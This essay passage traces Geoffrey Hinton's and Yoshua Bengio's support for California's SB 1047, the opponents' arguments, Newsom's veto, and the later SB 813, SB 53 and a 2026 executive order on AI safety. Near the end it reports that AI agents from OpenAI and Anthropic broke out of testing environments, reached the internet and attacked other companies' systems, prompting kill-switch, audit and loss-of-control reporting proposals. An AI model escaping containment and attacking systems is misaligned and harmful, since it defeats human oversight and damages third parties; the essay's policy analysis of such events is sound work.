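Supporters of SB 1047 used Hinton mainly as a credential. In February, Wiener's office introduced him and Bengio as the two most cited researchers in machine learning, and other people kept naming them together. In July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) put the two "AI luminaries" first in a list of the bill's supporters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed them too. After the veto, the sponsors named only these two of their academic backers in a press release, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

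High citation counts are good evidence that a scientist understands neural networks, and some evidence that they can judge where the technology is going. But citation counts have little bearing on whether startups would leave California or how a court would interpret "reasonable care". Opponents could also point to Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

By the summer, the argument had become bitter. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Goldman in July.

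### Bengio's reply to Li

Fei-Fei Li had argued in Fortune that the bill was well-intended but would harm the American AI ecosystem. Bengio, not Hinton, answered her in the same magazine on 15 August. He praised her scientific work but disagreed with most of her case.

Bengio repeated much of the August letter's argument about the burden on companies, including the $100 million threshold and the voluntary promises that large developers had already made. He added that if those promises became law, careful companies would no longer risk falling behind less careful competitors.

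His answer on open source was better, because it dealt with Li's actual objection. He said he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances. His example was an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could take the model back. The example shows that releasing a model is irreversible, but not that SB 1047 would have helped, since Wiener's office had said in February that no existing system was powerful enough for the bill to cover.

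Bengio also praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, then wrote a few lines later that companies could not be left to "grade their own homework". The outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit partly resolve this contradiction, but he mentioned neither.

Bengio hoped that "additional key amendments" would meet some of the industry's concerns. The Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted major amendments that same day. Bengio had therefore said publicly that he was open to some changes, whereas Hinton had signed a warning against removing the bill's basic measures and added nothing of his own.

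### What the opponents answered

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li as the "Godmother of AI" when she opposed the bill. Journalists often call Hinton the "godfather of AI", so both sides could cite a famous scientist with a similar nickname, and a legislator who knew nothing about AI could not have chosen between them on that basis.

In September, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He blamed their inexperience, their naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". VentureBeat presented his remarks as a direct response to Hinton's endorsement of the employees' statement, under a heading about a "battle of the AI titans".

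Most of LeCun's charge cannot apply to Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for over forty years and, since leaving Google, had no employer whose lead he could overestimate. It fits the other people behind the September statement, who were current and former employees of AI companies. Only the charge of naivety could apply to Hinton, and it amounted to a disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Hinton had admitted in February that he failed to foresee the progress of the previous forty years, but in that case he had underestimated AI, not overestimated it.

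VentureBeat also treated Hinton's support as news, dating it to the day before LeCun's post. Hinton had first endorsed the bill seven months earlier, and his name had been on the August letter for a month. A reader would have thought that a famous scientist had only just decided to support the bill.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised a more serious objection in a TIME article quoted by VentureBeat. He said the bill made the mistake of "regulating a general purpose technology rather than applications of that technology". On this view, the law should punish the person who uses a model to commit fraud or make a weapon, not the model's developer. He told Goldman that he would welcome a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, for example.

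Regulating how AI is used works well for harms like deepfakes, where the state can find the culprit and the damage is limited, but badly for the harms SB 1047 covers. Someone planning to kill thousands of people is already breaking the law, and a further ban on using AI to do it is unlikely to stop them. Only the developer can test and restrict a model before someone misuses it. Ng's objection still has some force for open models, because their developers lose control of them on release.

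Ng also told Goldman in July that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Nothing indicates that he was replying to Hinton, though both used the word "sensible."

NetChoice and seven other groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council, asked Newsom for a veto in a joint letter in August. Like Ng, they argued that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and they said the amendments had not fixed this. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the same objection applies to any law meant to prevent a first catastrophe. They quoted research that language models cannot learn independently and so do not threaten humanity's existence. This does not address most of the bill's concerns, since a model can help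 a person build a weapon without learning anything on its own.

The groups also appealed to scientific authority. Their letter cited opposition from academics at "world-leading universities" but did not mention academics who supported the bill. None of these opponents appears to have answered Hinton by name. Li, Ng and the industry groups argued against the bill, Pelosi relied on Li, and LeCun's remarks quoted by VentureBeat were about supporters in general. One reason may be that Hinton, unlike Bengio, had said little for them to answer.

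### Interests on both sides

Each camp accused the other of acting from self-interest or ideology. Li's startup, World Labs, had taken money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. LeCun worked for Meta, another opponent, and Ng's business was in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", according to Goldman.

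Supporters had interests too. The centre's advocacy arm sponsored the bill and had helped shape it, so it was partly praising its own work. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. His centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (EA), a movement with a strong interest in the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's backers as "EA just doing EA things". Other critics suspected large AI companies of wanting regulation because it would burden smaller rivals, but that is a weak explanation of this bill, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it.

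These connections are a reason to check people's claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true. Li could have been right about open source even with Andreessen Horowitz as an investor, and Hendrycks could have been right about weapons while advising xAI. Hinton had fewer obvious connections of this kind than most, since he no longer worked for an AI company.

### The veto

Newsom hinted at a veto at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in mid-September, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

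Newsom's main reason for the veto was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A large model would face "stringent standards" even when it performed "the most basic functions", he wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models outside the law might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted a future bill to concentrate on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California.

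Newsom's objection about size is weaker than it looks. Legislators used size as a rough proxy for what a model could do, partly to spare small companies. A bill that also covered small models would have angered the same opponents even more. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, applies to large developers.

In his veto message, Newsom did accept the supporters' basic case for acting early. "I agree with the author", he wrote, adding that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he named no scientist on either side. Mowshowitz reproduced the message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

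On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop new rules, along with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He did not pick any of the four professors who had signed the August letter, one of whom, Stuart Russell, was also at Berkeley. He also announced that he had signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

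Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He wrote "We won!" and said that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised.

### Whether Hinton's support changed anything

There is no direct evidence that Hinton persuaded any legislator. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously in May, when the industry's campaign had hardly begun, and the bill probably did not need his support then. By the time of the Assembly vote, which was much closer, Hinton had done more for the bill.

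The August letter is a slightly better test because the professors asked legislators for something specific, which was to keep the bill's basic measures. Legislators kept most of them when they amended the bill a week later, but the changes that weakened it largely followed proposals from Anthropic, which had offered its support in return. Hinton couldn't make a similar offer because he already backed the bill.

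Governor Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that a decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been half joking. He did not mention Hinton, and there is no sign that Hinton called him. More than 125 figures from the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign the bill, and the Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking him to "veto the chains that hold us down".

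The limited evidence suggests that opponents had more influence on the decision. Newsom's main reason for the veto was close to Ng's objection, and he turned to Li for advice. Hinton and Bengio may have helped make concern about catastrophic risk respectable enough for Newsom to accept it even in his veto message, but the record is not enough to show this.

Hinton's effect on news coverage is easier to see. Journalists kept mentioning him through the veto, when Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* named him and Bengio as the notable researchers backing the bill.

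### SB 813 and SB 53

Hinton seems to have made no public comment on the veto when it happened, and Senator Scott Wiener's office relied on his February statement instead.

Hinton's next known endorsement of a California AI bill was for SB 813, a gentler bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. On 17 April 2025 he was the first of 21 signatories to a letter supporting it. The other three professors behind the August letter, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, also signed. According to the letter, which the advocacy organisation Fathom (2025) put online, the state's Attorney General would accredit independent bodies to set safety standards for AI. The scheme was "entirely voluntary", and developers who joined would receive "certain legal protections".

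In 2024 Hinton had wanted "legislation with real teeth". SB 813 proposed a voluntary scheme with little means of enforcement, but he and the other signatories called it "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". He may have concluded that this was the most California would accept after the veto, or that independent experts could keep standards current better than legislators could. The letter gives some support to the second explanation, because the signatories stressed how hard it is for traditional agencies to regulate such a fast-changing technology. They also said that many of them thought more had to be done.

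Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). By then the bodies were called independent verification organisations, and a different state office, the Government Operations Agency, was responsible for applications. OpenAI supported the law, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it. Hinton had endorsed an early version of the bill before it was changed, as he had with SB 1047.

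SB 53 came between the two events, in September 2025. Newsom's 2024 advisers had published their report that June, and he later wrote that SB 53 built on its recommendations. Li, one of those advisers, had opposed SB 1047 but helped shape the law that replaced it. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and, unlike SB 1047, does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents involving at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

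### What Newsom revived in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Newsom responded on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which he also cited apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products. The industry groups could no longer have called the whole subject theoretical, although these events fell well short of the mass casualties the groups had written about.

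The order revived two requirements of SB 1047, a "kill switch" and outside audits, as proposals. CalMatters made the comparison in a story that Lost Coast Outpost republished as *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), and noted that SB 1047 would also have clarified developers' legal liability. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether these two requirements and two other changes to the law would be feasible and effective. He did not impose either requirement on companies or ask for advice on liability. He also set deadlines for state agencies to carry out the auditing laws he had just signed, but those laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor. The order mentions neither SB 1047 nor Hinton.

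The agency worked with four outside experts. One of them, the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, had signed the SB 813 letter with Hinton. Their recommendations came out on 18 November, and in several places they go further than the bill Newsom had vetoed:

| Subject | SB 1047, final text (2024) | Newsom's order (September 2026) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | Asks about a kill switch that outsiders would verify | Developers must show they can shut models down; the state could order it in an emergency |
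| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Asks about placing auditors inside companies | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Safety rules | Developers write and publish their own protocol | Asks about independent verification of companies' safety frameworks | The state sets baseline standards |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Asks about including loss of control | Broader reporting, with critical incidents due within 48 hours |

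State law currently sets a 15-day deadline for critical incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The experts also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, a power that was never in SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) described this as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm.

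SB 1047 might not have prevented the incidents of 2026. The bill dealt only with critical harm, and a smaller cyberattack could have fallen below that threshold. Its audit and shutdown requirements might still have made companies more careful. Meanwhile, the state is testing what it can do under existing law. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents.

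Newsom's office then gathered endorsements much as Wiener's had in 2024. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Jason Wolfe called the proposals "very sensible responses to the current situation".

None of the recommendations is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The new Legislature meets on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, will probably decide whether to sign any bill.
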